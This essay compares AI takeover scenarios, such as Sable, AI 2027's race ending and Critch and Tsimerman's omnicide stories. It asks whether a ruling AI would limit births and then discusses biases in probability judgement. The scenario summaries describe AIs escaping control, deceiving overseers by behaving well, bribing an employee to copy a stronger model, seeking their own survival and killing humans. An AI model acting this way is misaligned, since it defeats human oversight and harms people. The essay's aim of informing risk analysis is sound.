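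A company called Galvanic trains Sable and sets it to work on hard mathematical problems, using an enormous number of processors. Sable doesn't reason in a human language, so nobody notices when it concludes that it could satisfy its own strange preferences better if Galvanic didn't control it. Copies of it escape, acquire money and computers, and recruit people, many of whom don't know they are working for an AI. At this stage Sable still needs humans, because they run the power stations and chip factories.

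So Sable instead makes people dependent on machines by designing a virus that gives them cancer. The survivors turn to AI for treatments and to robots for the work that the sick and dead used to do. Once machines can maintain the whole economy, Sable makes itself far more intelligent and remakes the planet for its own purposes, leaving nowhere for people to live.

This scenario makes the same three claims as the race ending, and humans again survive for a time. Sable uses the virus to reduce the population so that people will need more machines, but it has no target number. The last deaths are a by-product. This fits a MIRI statement, quoted in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), in which a misaligned superintelligence wipes out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations".

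### Five stories of omnicide

The mathematicians Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for people who ask how AI might kill everyone. The paper sorts omnicides, events that kill all or almost all humans, by who intends the killing: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI. It includes a short story for each case. Critch and Tsimerman present these as possibilities that people can avoid, and hope that telling them in public will make preventive measures easier to support.

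The story with no killer begins with language models answering business letters. Robots become common, then win legal rights, partly because they make pleasant friends and argue well for their own equality. AI politicians are very good at the job. By 2030 robots are doing most of the world's work and buying most of its products, and humans are a small minority of voters and customers. Farmland then earns more under solar panels than under crops. People protest, but they lack the money and votes to change this, and most of them starve. No single AI system rules this world, and every step until the end is legal or popular.

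In the three stories with human killers, AI mainly serves as a weapon or speeds up events. In one, states program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when a rival crosses a line, and small incidents escalate into a war that nobody can stop. In another, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine to protect its staff and to bargain with, but the negotiations fail. In the third, small groups that want to wipe out humanity rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until it works. None of the three stories includes a ruling AI or requires an AI to want anything.

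In the fifth story, society has confined general-purpose AI to special facilities, where it may affect only people who consent, while simpler systems operate outside them without this restriction. One of these simpler systems, which produces social media content, has developed a humanlike wish to survive. It bribes and frightens an employee into copying a more capable AI for it, and the two systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A large minority of humanity accepts them as a government. A world war follows, and the AIs' side wins.

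At first this scenario resembles *Life 3.0*. The survivors live pleasantly under AI rule, and many fall in love with AI systems whose job is to keep them calm. Meanwhile, the ruling AIs quietly build an economy that can run without people. Once it is ready, they harvest living things, including humans, for materials and fuel.

Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. They reason that killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is a moral failing. Their taxonomy therefore excludes an AI that causes human extinction by limiting births, as in Tegmark's "descendants" scenario.

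### Accounts without a single ruler

In March 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, published a blog post called "What failure looks like". Its stated purpose was to replace the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. Christiano thought real failure would probably look different, and he described it in two parts.

In one part of the scenario, people get better and better at optimising whatever they can measure. It is easier, for instance, to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, or to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. The measures look good and the economy grows, but what people actually want has less and less influence on what happens. There may be no particular day when things clearly go wrong. In the other part, systems learn to seek influence because it helped them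 score well in training. They behave well as long as doing so is useful to them. Then a shock, such as a war or a natural disaster, sets off a chain of failures in automated systems, and people cannot regain control.

Both parts of Christiano's post describe a loss of control, but the post includes no world government, policy on births or death toll. It also no longer reflects his expectations about timing. According to Zvi, by November 2026 Christiano thought AI could take over within six to twelve months at the current pace, and was calling for a pause.

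*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could slowly lose control of society to AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on them. Companies needed workers and customers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas needed human minds to spread. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to look after people weakens. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep in others, since whoever holds the money can shape laws and opinion. Kulveit and colleagues wanted to show that this could be an existential catastrophe even without a hostile AI or any sudden advance, and to call for research and international coordination.

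These scenarios don't require anyone to build a single superintelligence, and no particular AI has to gain the power that people lose. The population's fate depends on whether anyone still has a reason to feed people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents one such scenario as a flowchart, from capable AI to widespread use, to lost jobs, to people who can't afford basic necessities. The population could shrink drastically without anyone having chosen its size. Humanity starves in the same way in Critch and Tsimerman's robot economy.

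*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts, observes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress alongside the slow loss of human influence. That is a lot to assume over decades, because a financial crash, a war or a change of government could break the trend, and people who are losing influence might notice in time to respond. Sudden scenarios leave less time for interruptions, but they assume much faster progress.

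### How the stories end

Taken together, the works above contain fifteen endings, if only the Omega story and the three outcomes described here count from *Life 3.0*.

- Eight end with all or nearly all humans dead: the descendants outcome, the race ending, Sable and the five omnicides.
- Three end in lost influence without a stated death toll: both parts of Christiano's post, and gradual disempowerment.
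- Two leave a small group of humans in charge of a superintelligence: the Omega story and the slowdown ending.
- Two leave people alive under an AI that regulates their numbers: the benevolent dictator and the zookeeper.

Regulated survival is therefore rare, and both cases come from one book whose author was deliberately collecting a wide range of futures. The count doesn't show how likely each outcome is. Critch and Tsimerman supply five of the eight extinctions because they set out to write about extinction, and a different selection of works would change the totals. The count does suggest that specialists who try to tell a takeover story step by step seldom end with an AI that requires people to have permits for births.

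In the race ending, Sable's story and the omnicide by AI, the machines keep humans alive only while they still need human labour or cooperation. Once an automated economy can run without people, the machines kill them or let them die. Tegmark's dictator and zookeeper, by contrast, keep people alive for reasons other than their work.

### Fiction and the scenarios compared

The table compares stories in which people lose control to AI, so it leaves out the Omega story, the slowdown ending and the three omnicides committed by humans.

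| Story | Motive | Speed | AI systems | Human help | Visibility | Fate of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fiction** | | | | | | |
| Asimov's Machines | Protect humanity | Gradual | Four | Officials follow their instructions | Hidden | Prosperous |
| Colossus | End war, then grow | Fast | Two, linked | Government hands over missiles | Announced to the world | Alive, under threat |
| Skynet | Remove a threat | Sudden | One network | Military hands over weapons | Obvious | Mostly killed |
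| Computers in *Logan's Run* | Hold numbers down | Unexplained | One city's computers | Police hunt runaways | Open | Dead at thirty |
| Thunderhead | Human welfare | Gradual | One | People welcome it; scythes kill | Open | Alive, with culling by humans |
| **Scenarios** | | | | | | |
| Benevolent dictator | Human welfare | Unspecified | One | Most people approve | Open | Alive, with birth limits |
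| Zookeeper | Curiosity | Unspecified | One | Unspecified | Open | A small captive population |
| Consensus-1 (race ending) | Research and growth | About three years | Many copies; two rivals merge | Executives, officials, investors | Hidden until the killing | All killed |
| Sable | Strange preferences from training | Fast once it escapes | Many copies of one model | Unwitting recruits | Hidden | All killed |
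| Omnicide by AI | Survival, then profit | A few years | Two | A bribed employee, then willing allies | Announced, but the final plan is secret | Ruled, then killed |
| Robot economy | No intent to kill | Several years | Very many | Customers and voters | Open | Mostly starve |
| Christiano's post | Measurable targets; influence | Gradual, perhaps with a sudden end | Many | Nearly everyone uses them | Hard to recognise | Unstated |
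| Gradual disempowerment | None needed | Gradual | Many | Companies, states, consumers | Visible piece by piece | Influence lost; survival uncertain |

The scenarios resemble fiction more than the usual contrast with Hollywood suggests. Asimov's Machines hide their purposes as well as Consensus-1 does, and Colossus makes a deal with its foreign counterpart decades before *AI 2027* describes a similar deal. In nearly every row of the table, people hand over something important before the trouble starts.

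The biggest difference relevant to loss of control is the delay before anyone gets hurt. Skynet attacks almost as soon as it can. In the race ending, humans probably lose their last chance to choose their own future in December 2027, but the killing doesn't start until mid-2030. In between, the economy booms, new medicines arrive every week, and the researchers who gave warnings are mocked. Anyone waiting for an attack as proof that humans had lost control would have found out too late to act. In such a world, good behaviour is weak evidence that a system is trustworthy, because a patient misaligned system would also behave well.

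The AI's need for human help is also a reason for hope, because people could refuse at each step. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a committee has to vote for continued use, generals have to take people out of the loop, and governments have to grant land and permits for robot factories. *AI 2027* also emphasizes who inspects the AI's work. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's computer security and designs its own successor, so people already depend on it by the time anyone is seriously worried about it.

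How much an off switch could do depends on how many systems there are. Will Smith's detective can end VIKI's rule by destroying one machine. Agent-4 exists in hundreds of thousands of copies, and in the slowdown ending OpenBrain defeats it by stopping the copies from coordinating, well before shutting them down. The gradual accounts have no conspiracy to break up. Like Asimov's Byerley, the people in them depend on the machines for food, and those who could switch the machines off might be profiting from them.

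An AI's motives, such as Agent-4's love of research or a sincere wish for people to be happy, affect whether people survive and how they live afterwards. But motives matter less than films suggest, because they don't affect whether people can overrule the AI. Tegmark's dictator, which wants people to be happy, is as hard to remove as Consensus-1.

Researchers' scenarios also use storytelling. Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to make it engaging, and its whistleblower, 6–4 vote and treacherous peace treaty would all suit a thriller. Kokotajlo and colleagues defend the detail by saying that tabletop exercises and a concrete plot forced them to consider questions they would otherwise have skipped. That is a good reason to write such a story, but the vote count and the dozen biological weapons are still invented. The less dramatic parts are the most worth testing against real events, namely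 whether developers can tell an honest model from one that has learned to look honest, and how much of the checking they leave to other AIs.

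## Whether a ruling AI would have reason to limit the population

Suppose an AI already rules the world, and each person alive uses the same amount of its resources. It then prefers the population at which its total gain from people most exceeds the value of the resources they use. If people are worth nothing to it, that population is zero. If every extra person is worth more to it than the resources they use, it has no reason to limit the population. It has reason to set a cap only if the first million people matter a good deal to it and the nine-billionth hardly matters.

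Many people who love dogs have theirs neutered because they want one or two and couldn't look after twelve. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that computers in control might keep people as pets, if people were lucky. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who quotes the remark, objects that people would still be pets even if their owners were kind. Tegmark's zookeeper AI similarly wants some humans but not many, and keeps a few out of curiosity.

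A ruling AI could have reason to limit the population if people competed with it or threatened it. It could also be literally pursuing a goal that is easier to achieve with fewer people, such as protecting the environment. Or it could want to spare people the consequences of endless population growth.

### Rivals and threats

The argument that an AI would limit the population because people are its rivals assumes that people use things the AI wants, or could still harm it, and that reducing their number is the easiest remedy. The general argument that an AI would seek resources supports the first assumption, but people use very little. Redwood Research estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and deprive it of well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as software copies of their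 brains might reduce that to a trillionth. A commenter on the blog post *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion.

These guesses are about an AI that can wait and has all of space to expand into. Redwood accepts that a month could matter a great deal to an impatient AI, or to several AIs in an industrial race. But if the guesses are roughly right, a ruling AI would have little reason to cap the population, because it would have enough resources to keep everyone alive if it cared even slightly about people, and no reason to keep anyone alive if it didn't.

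The exception is an AI that cares very slightly about humans and uses as few resources as it can on them. Redwood points out that such an AI might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping humans alive in a shelter. A shelter holds only so many people, so somebody would have to limit births inside it. This is probably the most believable way a hostile takeover could lead to birth permits.

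An AI would have more reason to limit the population out of fear during a takeover than after one. Without complete dominance, it might improve its chances of keeping power by killing most of the population, though Redwood adds that sparing people could also win it human allies for a while. Once it has lasting power, which is the scenario's third claim, nobody can dislodge it, so it should have much less to fear. Even before that, the number of people is a poor measure of the danger they pose. A few hundred engineers with a data centre could be more dangerous than a billion people without electricity, because the engineers might build a rival AI. An AI worried about rivals would therefore gain more from monitoring chip factories than from limiting the population.

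In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects an AI takeover to end either in relatively few deaths or in extinction. Levin argues that humans would fight back against machines whose industry was killing them, so the machines could let people die off as a side effect only if they had already disempowered everyone almost at once. If that is right, an AI is unlikely to cull humanity and leave a remnant. A slow decline in population under birth limits could still fit the outcome with few deaths.

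### Goals taken literally

In a *New York Times* article, Russell (2019) imagined a superintelligent climate control system told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels. The system concludes that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. The example depends on four premises: the goal mentions carbon dioxide but leaves out human welfare, people raise carbon dioxide levels, removing people is the easiest way to lower them, and nobody can stop the system. A system told to minimise suffering could reach the same conclusion, since there would be nobody left to suffer.

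Both goals lead to extinction, though. To cap the population instead, an AI would need a goal that includes a reason to keep people as well as a reason to have fewer. An AI that wanted the highest possible average standard of living might prefer a small, rich population. One that wanted the largest possible total of happiness might push for more births, as long as each extra life was worth living. The simplest way to get a fixed number is for a human to write one into the AI's instructions, in which case the idea of a cap came from a person.

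The premise about the easiest method is also weak. Much of the extra carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries after the last person died, so the system would have to remove it anyway, and it could do that while people were still alive. Limiting births would take even longer. Resource use also doesn't simply rise and fall with the number of people. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, forecasts that the world's primary energy consumption will peak in 2035 and then fall by about 6% by 2060. The United Nations expects the population to grow to 10 billion by 2060.

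Russell's climate controller is also quite unlike the language models people use today, because its only goal is to lower one number and it doesn't understand why people care about that number.

### The arithmetic of endless growth

The well-meaning ruler has the best motive of the three, because it values people and still has reason to limit their numbers. The argument is that the population keeps growing at a steady rate, resources grow more slowly, and people will not restrain themselves, so a ruler that cares how their descendants live has to restrain them.

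A population growing 1% a year doubles in about 70 years and grows roughly 21,000-fold in 1,000 years. A population of 8.2 billion would reach about 170 trillion in that time, with less than a square metre of land per person.

Leaving Earth only postpones the problem. If settlers spread out in every direction at a top speed v, then after t years they can have reached a sphere with a volume of

(4/3) × π × (v × t)³.

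Between year 1,000 and year 2,000, that volume grows eightfold while the population grows another 21,000-fold, so each person's share of the space shrinks to about 1/2,600 of what it was. In year t, the sphere's volume grows by about 3/t, which is 3% in year 100, 1% in year 300 and 0.3% in year 1,000. If the population grows at 1% a year, room per person therefore increases for three centuries and then shrinks. If it grows at 0.1%, room per person starts to shrink after 3,000 years. Faster ships make the sphere bigger but do not change when the shrinking starts. Bostrom (2004) makes the same point about expansion at the speed of light in *The Future of Human Evolution*.

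Steady population growth at any rate must eventually end, with or without AI. But the human population isn't growing steadily. The UN's latest projection, *World Population Prospects 2024*, shows it rising from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, an average of less than 0.4% a year, then falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% ten years earlier.

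Budget cuts have delayed the UN's next population projections from 2026 to 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*. The new projections could well be lower. China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024, and Wood Mackenzie cites a UN scenario with low birth rates in which world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100.

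Women now have about 2.25 children on average. At the replacement level of 2.1, each generation is about as large as the one before. [Re]Group gives 2036 as the year the world is projected to drop below that level. The population keeps growing for decades afterwards because so many young people are already alive. The United Nations attributes 79% of the growth up to 2054 to this momentum.

Once population momentum runs out, the decline from low fertility compounds, just as growth does. The table starts from 10 billion people, with fertility and lifespans held constant. Ten generations take about 300 years.

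| Births per woman | Each generation compared with the last | After 3 generations | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Same size | 10 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 1.8 | Six-sevenths | 6.3 billion | 4.6 billion | 2.1 billion |
| 1.4 | Two-thirds | 3.0 billion | 1.3 billion | 0.17 billion |

The bottom row is plausible. Nearly a fifth of all countries, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, have fewer than 1.4 births per woman. For the 24 of them whose populations had already peaked, the UN estimates a 0.1% chance of a return to 2.1 births per woman within thirty years. An AI that took power this century and wanted to keep the human population steady would eventually have to encourage births.

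Even if death were abolished, as in Shusterman's *Scythe*, the population would eventually level off unless women averaged more than about two children. For example, if a generation of a billion people never died and women in each generation averaged 1.4 children, there would be 700 million children, 490 million grandchildren, and so on, and the total would level off at about 3.3 billion.

Population growth could still return. Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control and whose women had nine children on average in a study he cites. If a group of 50,000 people kept that up and lost nobody, it would pass ten billion in the ninth generation, after about 250 years. Real communities lose members and change their customs, and this one would have to resist both for all that time while nearly everybody else wanted small families. But in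 the long run, people who want many children leave more descendants than people who don't, and Bostrom expects that in an otherwise unchanging world Thomas Malthus would eventually be proved right. Malthus, an English economist, argued around 1800 that rising wages lead to more surviving children, who push wages down again. The growth argument therefore applies over many centuries and has little bearing on a machine that takes over in the 2030s.

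A ruler that did face such growth could use gentler methods than permits. The UN notes that educating girls and raising the age at which women first give birth slow population growth, and that the countries of sub-Saharan Africa would have 3.8% fewer people in 2054 without births to girls under 18. An AI good enough at governing to run the world could presumably limit growth mostly through schools, contraception and tax rates. This is more a reason to doubt that it would use permits or killing than a reason to doubt the fifth claim as a whole. An AI that used persuasion to reach a population target would still be controlling the population, and people might never notice.

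### Competition and the singleton

A population limit has to be enforceable everywhere, or the descendants of people who ignore it will eventually outnumber everyone else. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls an authority with that reach a "singleton" and defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, and so could a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of great powers or even a moral code that everyone upheld.

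*The Future of Human Evolution* explains why a limit on population might be necessary. Bostrom observes that people don't try very hard to reproduce. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. Human desires evolved under older conditions and haven't adapted to present ones. Because of this, and because pregnancy and childhood are slow, incomes have been able to grow faster than populations for two centuries. If people tried much harder to reproduce, or could do it much faster, the population could outgrow the economy until most people lived close to subsistence.

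Bostrom's deeper worry is about what sort of creature would outcompete the rest. Suppose that people can one day scan their brains and run as software, and that some of them hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, or give up everything except work. They may earn more and make more copies of themselves than those who still spend time on friendship, music and jokes. A rich and busy civilisation might eventually contain nobody who enjoys it, or even nobody who is conscious. A society could try to stop such competitors from appearing, but Bostrom thinks that this would require freezing all change, and that some people alive today would gladly become such competitors.

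The alternative is to change the rewards, for example by taxing the efficient drudges and subsidising the people who have hobbies. Only an authority with no rivals can keep this up for long. A country that tries it alone becomes less productive, so rivals without the policy outgrow it, and the same selection continues between countries instead of between individuals.

The reasoning shows that a singleton could restrain reproduction, but not that it would want to. Bostrom doesn't claim that evolution is likely to take the bad course. The tools he proposes to protect people who enjoy life are mostly taxes, subsidies and property rights, with outright bans only for the most dangerous kinds of agent. If property rights held, such people could lose the competition and still live on in undiminished numbers, while owning a shrinking share of the universe. Bostrom would still call that a disaster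 because of the waste, but most people might live with it quite happily.

As Bostrom says, a singleton has dangers of its own. If it goes wrong, so does all of civilisation, whereas other states can overtake a state that adopts a ruinous policy, or intervene.

### Minds that can be copied

The growth argument applies to the near future, not only the far future, if some of the population is software. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider AI systems that matter morally, whether because they are conscious or for some other reason. Anyone with spare hardware can copy such a mind exactly, and the copy is an adult from the start. *The Future of Human Evolution* suggests that such a population might double in days or less. At one doubling a week, a thousand copies would grow to outnumber humanity in 23 weeks.

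The number of AI copies can grow only as fast as the hardware to run them. Shulman and Bostrom expect people to keep building hardware as long as the copies earn enough to pay for it. Competition then pushes wages down towards the cost of running a machine, which may be too little for a human to live on. Welfare payments alone would not solve this, because each new copy would have a claim to them too. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal basic income would need rules on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run". Elections would also need new rules, because otherwise whoever could mass-produce voters would win.

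This is the strongest case for limiting reproduction soon, and it doesn't require the AI to be hostile or stupid. But the limits would apply to copying digital minds. The authorities would inspect data centres and private computers, and could leave human births unrestricted. Bostrom and Shulman themselves say that digital minds may need different rules from biological ones. Unless software copies count as humans, these limits are not population control in the scenario's sense.

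Equal concern for everybody could indirectly give a ruling AI a reason to limit the human population. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would follow if the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If energy were scarce, a ruler that cared equally about everybody would have a strong argument for favouring the digital minds, and might come to see each human birth as using energy that could support many of them instead. They warn that respecting such claims naively could be disastrous for humanity. Asimov's Machines and Tegmark's dictator never face this problem, since humans are the only people in their worlds.

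In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, the economist Robin Hanson argues against keeping digital minds under strong control. Hanson agrees that their cultures would change fast and soon dominate the world, but finds it inexplicable that anyone expects them to exterminate biological humans soon afterwards. In Hanson's view, people who want to control digital minds treat humanity's descendants as outsiders and see no value in what they might become.

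### Whether people would be useful

An AI that needed human workers would have reason to keep the population large. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that a superintelligence would have little reason to get rid of people, because they already build its data centres, make its chips, mine its rare earths and work late to improve it, all cheaply. He thinks force would be a clumsy way to keep them working when the AI could let them believe the work was their own idea. Stock also doubts that people and AI would want the same places, since humans need a thin, wet layer on the surface of one planet and computers work better in a cold vacuum.

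If Stock is right, people survive under AI rule and nobody limits their numbers, because more people means more chips. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would find humans a hindrance in almost any project. In chess, a human working with a program beats a human alone but loses to the program alone. Doctors who combine their judgement with an AI's diagnosis often do worse than the AI by itself.

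The disagreement is partly about timing. People are plainly useful to AI systems in 2026, but the companies that build robots are trying to change that. In Stock's account of how an AI could end humanity, it waits a hundred years while people train robots to do everything humans do, then switches itself off and leaves the world helpless. By then, people would no longer be useful to it. Earth would not be safe even if the AI preferred space, because a machine civilisation would start from the factories and power stations that are already here. Usefulness might protect people for decades, which is worth having, but the protection would run out, as it does in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

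### What reasoning can settle without observations

Some of these conclusions hold whatever AI systems turn out to be like. No population can grow at a constant percentage rate forever, because it can't spread faster than light. An AI that gets nothing from people also has no reason to keep a smaller number of them.

Whether a ruling AI would limit the population depends mostly on its values, which reasoning can't supply. Redwood Research gives perhaps an 85% chance that an AI which had taken over would care at least slightly about keeping humans alive. A commenter on Redwood's post shared many of its intuitions but put the chance no higher than 10–15%. Both made their estimates without having observed such an AI, and neither is making a logical mistake. Questions that come before that of birth limits are also unsettled. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book finds the book's main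 thesis unproven because three of them remain open: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

A ruling AI might also limit the population for a strange reason that a list of sensible motives would leave out. Its training data is full of humans, so it might pick up an odd preference about them in particular, perhaps for a certain number of them living in a certain way. Redwood puts the chance of a preference that would lead an AI to kill most people at about 8%, but gives no figure for one that would only fix their number. Being unable to think of a good reason for a cap is fairly weak evidence that a ruling AI wouldn't impose one, because its reasons might not look good to anybody else.

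## How detail changes judgements of probability

A motive makes an imagined AI ruler easier to believe in. If a story explains that the machine limits births to protect the environment, readers no longer have to wonder why a machine would bother. But an AI that limits births to protect the environment can't be more probable than an AI that limits births for any reason at all, because the second description includes the first. This is an instance of the conjunction rule: two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. In symbols,

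P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

The rule holds whether or not A and B are independent, and even if A would make B nearly certain.

### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether experts respect this rule when they think about the future. In July 1982 the two psychologists questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average answer was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from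 dominating.)

Students made the same mistake about natural disasters. They estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, but a 3.1% chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them gave two contradictory answers. This makes the experiment more relevant to AI scenarios, which people also usually encounter one at a time. A reader of *AI 2027* gets the detailed version and isn't also asked how likely the outcome is without the details.

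Tversky and Kahneman think the cause in the longer description misleads people. It is easier to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be if Russia invaded Poland than to judge how likely it is that both events will happen. People give a fairly high estimate for the first, which raises their estimate for the second.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. In another experiment, students read about a smuggler and ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation by probability. 23% ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee above the possibility that he was a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the list said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind straight away. Russell's climate controller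 has a motive of this kind. Few people would think of lowering carbon dioxide levels as a reason to kill everyone, but it makes sense as soon as they hear it.

The rule shows that the two averages from Istanbul are inconsistent, but not which group was further from the truth. Some forecasters given the shorter question may not have thought of Poland, a real danger that the longer question mentioned, and their answers may have been too low as a result. Raising the average for the shorter question would remove the inconsistency, and so would lowering the average for the longer one.

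Another objection is that people misunderstand the words "probability" or "and". Tversky and Kahneman had students bet on sequences of dice rolls so that nobody had to interpret either word. Most still preferred a longer sequence to a shorter one it contained, although the longer one could not be more likely to win.

The best-known of these experiments concerns Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated a later version of the experiment with 1,032 online participants. Asked about 100 people like Linda, one group estimated on average that 10 were bank tellers, and another group estimated that 19 were bank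 tellers and feminists. Rewording the question so that "bank tellers and feminists" could not be read as "bank tellers plus feminists" made no difference.

The same participants also read about James, a rebellious dropout from an artistic family. On average they estimated that 18 of 100 people like James were Republicans and 15 were both Republicans and artists, which is consistent. So the effect is real, but not every description produces it. Tversky and Kahneman wrote their problems to provoke the error, and they warn that the results don't show how common it is. The replication used sketches of people, not forecasts, so it provides little evidence about the size of the effect in stories about the future.

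### Imagining an event

Picturing an outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined Carter winning then rated his victory as more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. The students knew that the scene was hypothetical, according to Kitzmann and Mistele in *The Availability Heuristic*.

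Carroll also asked 93 students to imagine either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would receive an invitation to a major end-of-season game. However, the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's overall record, which is a reason for caution about the result.

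In both experiments, some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, and this had no further effect. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event made it seem likelier because people invented causes for it. Carroll concluded that making an event easier to imagine is enough to make it seem likelier. This suggests that a vivid scene could influence readers even if the story barely explains how it came about. The finding is compatible with the Poland result, where the question itself supplied the cause.

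Carroll's explanation relies on the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described in *Availability* as a habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. For instance, R is more common as the third letter of English words than as the first, but people tend to think the opposite because it is easier to recall words by their first letter. Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the letter task with about 2,900 participants and found the same bias. That supports the general mechanism, though judging letter positions is very different from imagining an election.

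Belief in an imagined event depends on prior knowledge as well as ease of imagination. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) report that people believe more strongly in an imagined event from their own future when it fits what they already know about their lives. Nobody has lived under an AI ruler, so people have no such personal knowledge to support a story about one. But many people have seen AI rulers in films, and those memories may partly take the place of experience. Researchers have to test this with texts about AI, because studies of elections and football can't settle it.

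### Longer descriptions of the same event

"Death by accident" and "death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, so their probabilities should be equal, but people usually give the longer description a higher probability. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) concluded that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. This mistake differs from the one about Poland, where an invasion followed by a diplomatic break can't be more probable than a break because it is a narrower possibility.

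Support theory makes two main predictions, which the experiments confirmed. Listing the components of a possibility ("unpacking" it) raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternatives lowers it. When there are only two possibilities, people's estimates add up to 100%, but when there are more, the separate estimates usually add up to more than 100%. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky describe the same finding in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, where they write that people generally judge a group of separate possibilities to be less likely than the sum of its parts. The effect is weaker when people estimate how many cases there are than when they estimate a probability.

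Participants might reasonably take a possibility's inclusion on the list as a hint that it matters. To test this, the experimenters asked people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was random, so it gave no such hint, yet the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

A person's estimate of the chance that people lose control of AI will probably rise if the question mentions an AI that escapes from a laboratory, a company that automates its own management, a state that automates its army, or any other route. It will probably fall if the question instead lists ways people might keep control, such as better inspection, a treaty or slower progress. Neither list contains evidence, but a list can remind people of something they had overlooked, so a change in their estimate isn't necessarily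 a mistake.

In later experiments, though, a list lowered people's estimate of an event's probability when it named only weak examples of the event. An implausible story about AI could therefore make loss of control seem less likely.

### The five claims with numbers

The table uses made-up probabilities for the scenario's five claims. Each figure in the second column is the probability that a claim is true if all the earlier claims are true. The last column shows the same calculation as a count out of 2,000 imagined futures.

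| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Probability of the story so far | Futures out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a superintelligence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| People lose control of it | 0.3 | 0.15 | 300 |
| It gains lasting power over the world | 0.5 | 0.075 | 150 |
| It keeps humans alive under its rule | 0.3 | 0.0225 | 45 |
| It limits their numbers | 0.4 | 0.009 | 18 |

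With these values, loss of control has a probability of 15% and the whole story has a probability of 0.9%.

One error is to give the story the same probability as loss of control. Someone might have good reasons for putting loss of control at 15%, but picture it as a world with birth permits and give that world 15% as well. The second estimate would be nearly 17 times too high, and it would direct attention to the wrong dangers. Of the 300 futures in which people lose control, 150 have no AI with lasting power over the world. In another 105, an AI has that power but doesn't keep humans alive under its rule, which mostly means extinction. In 27, it rules over living people and lets them have as many children as they like, and only the remaining 18 match the story.

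The opposite error is to dismiss loss of control because the story is far-fetched. Suppose a critic proves that no AI would ever ration births. The 0.4 and the 18 futures in the last row both become zero, but people still lose control in 300 futures. That number would stay the same even if the critic also proved that an AI could never gain lasting power over the world. To lower it, the critic would have to show that the probability of superintelligence is below 0.5, or that people would be better at controlling it than the table assumes.

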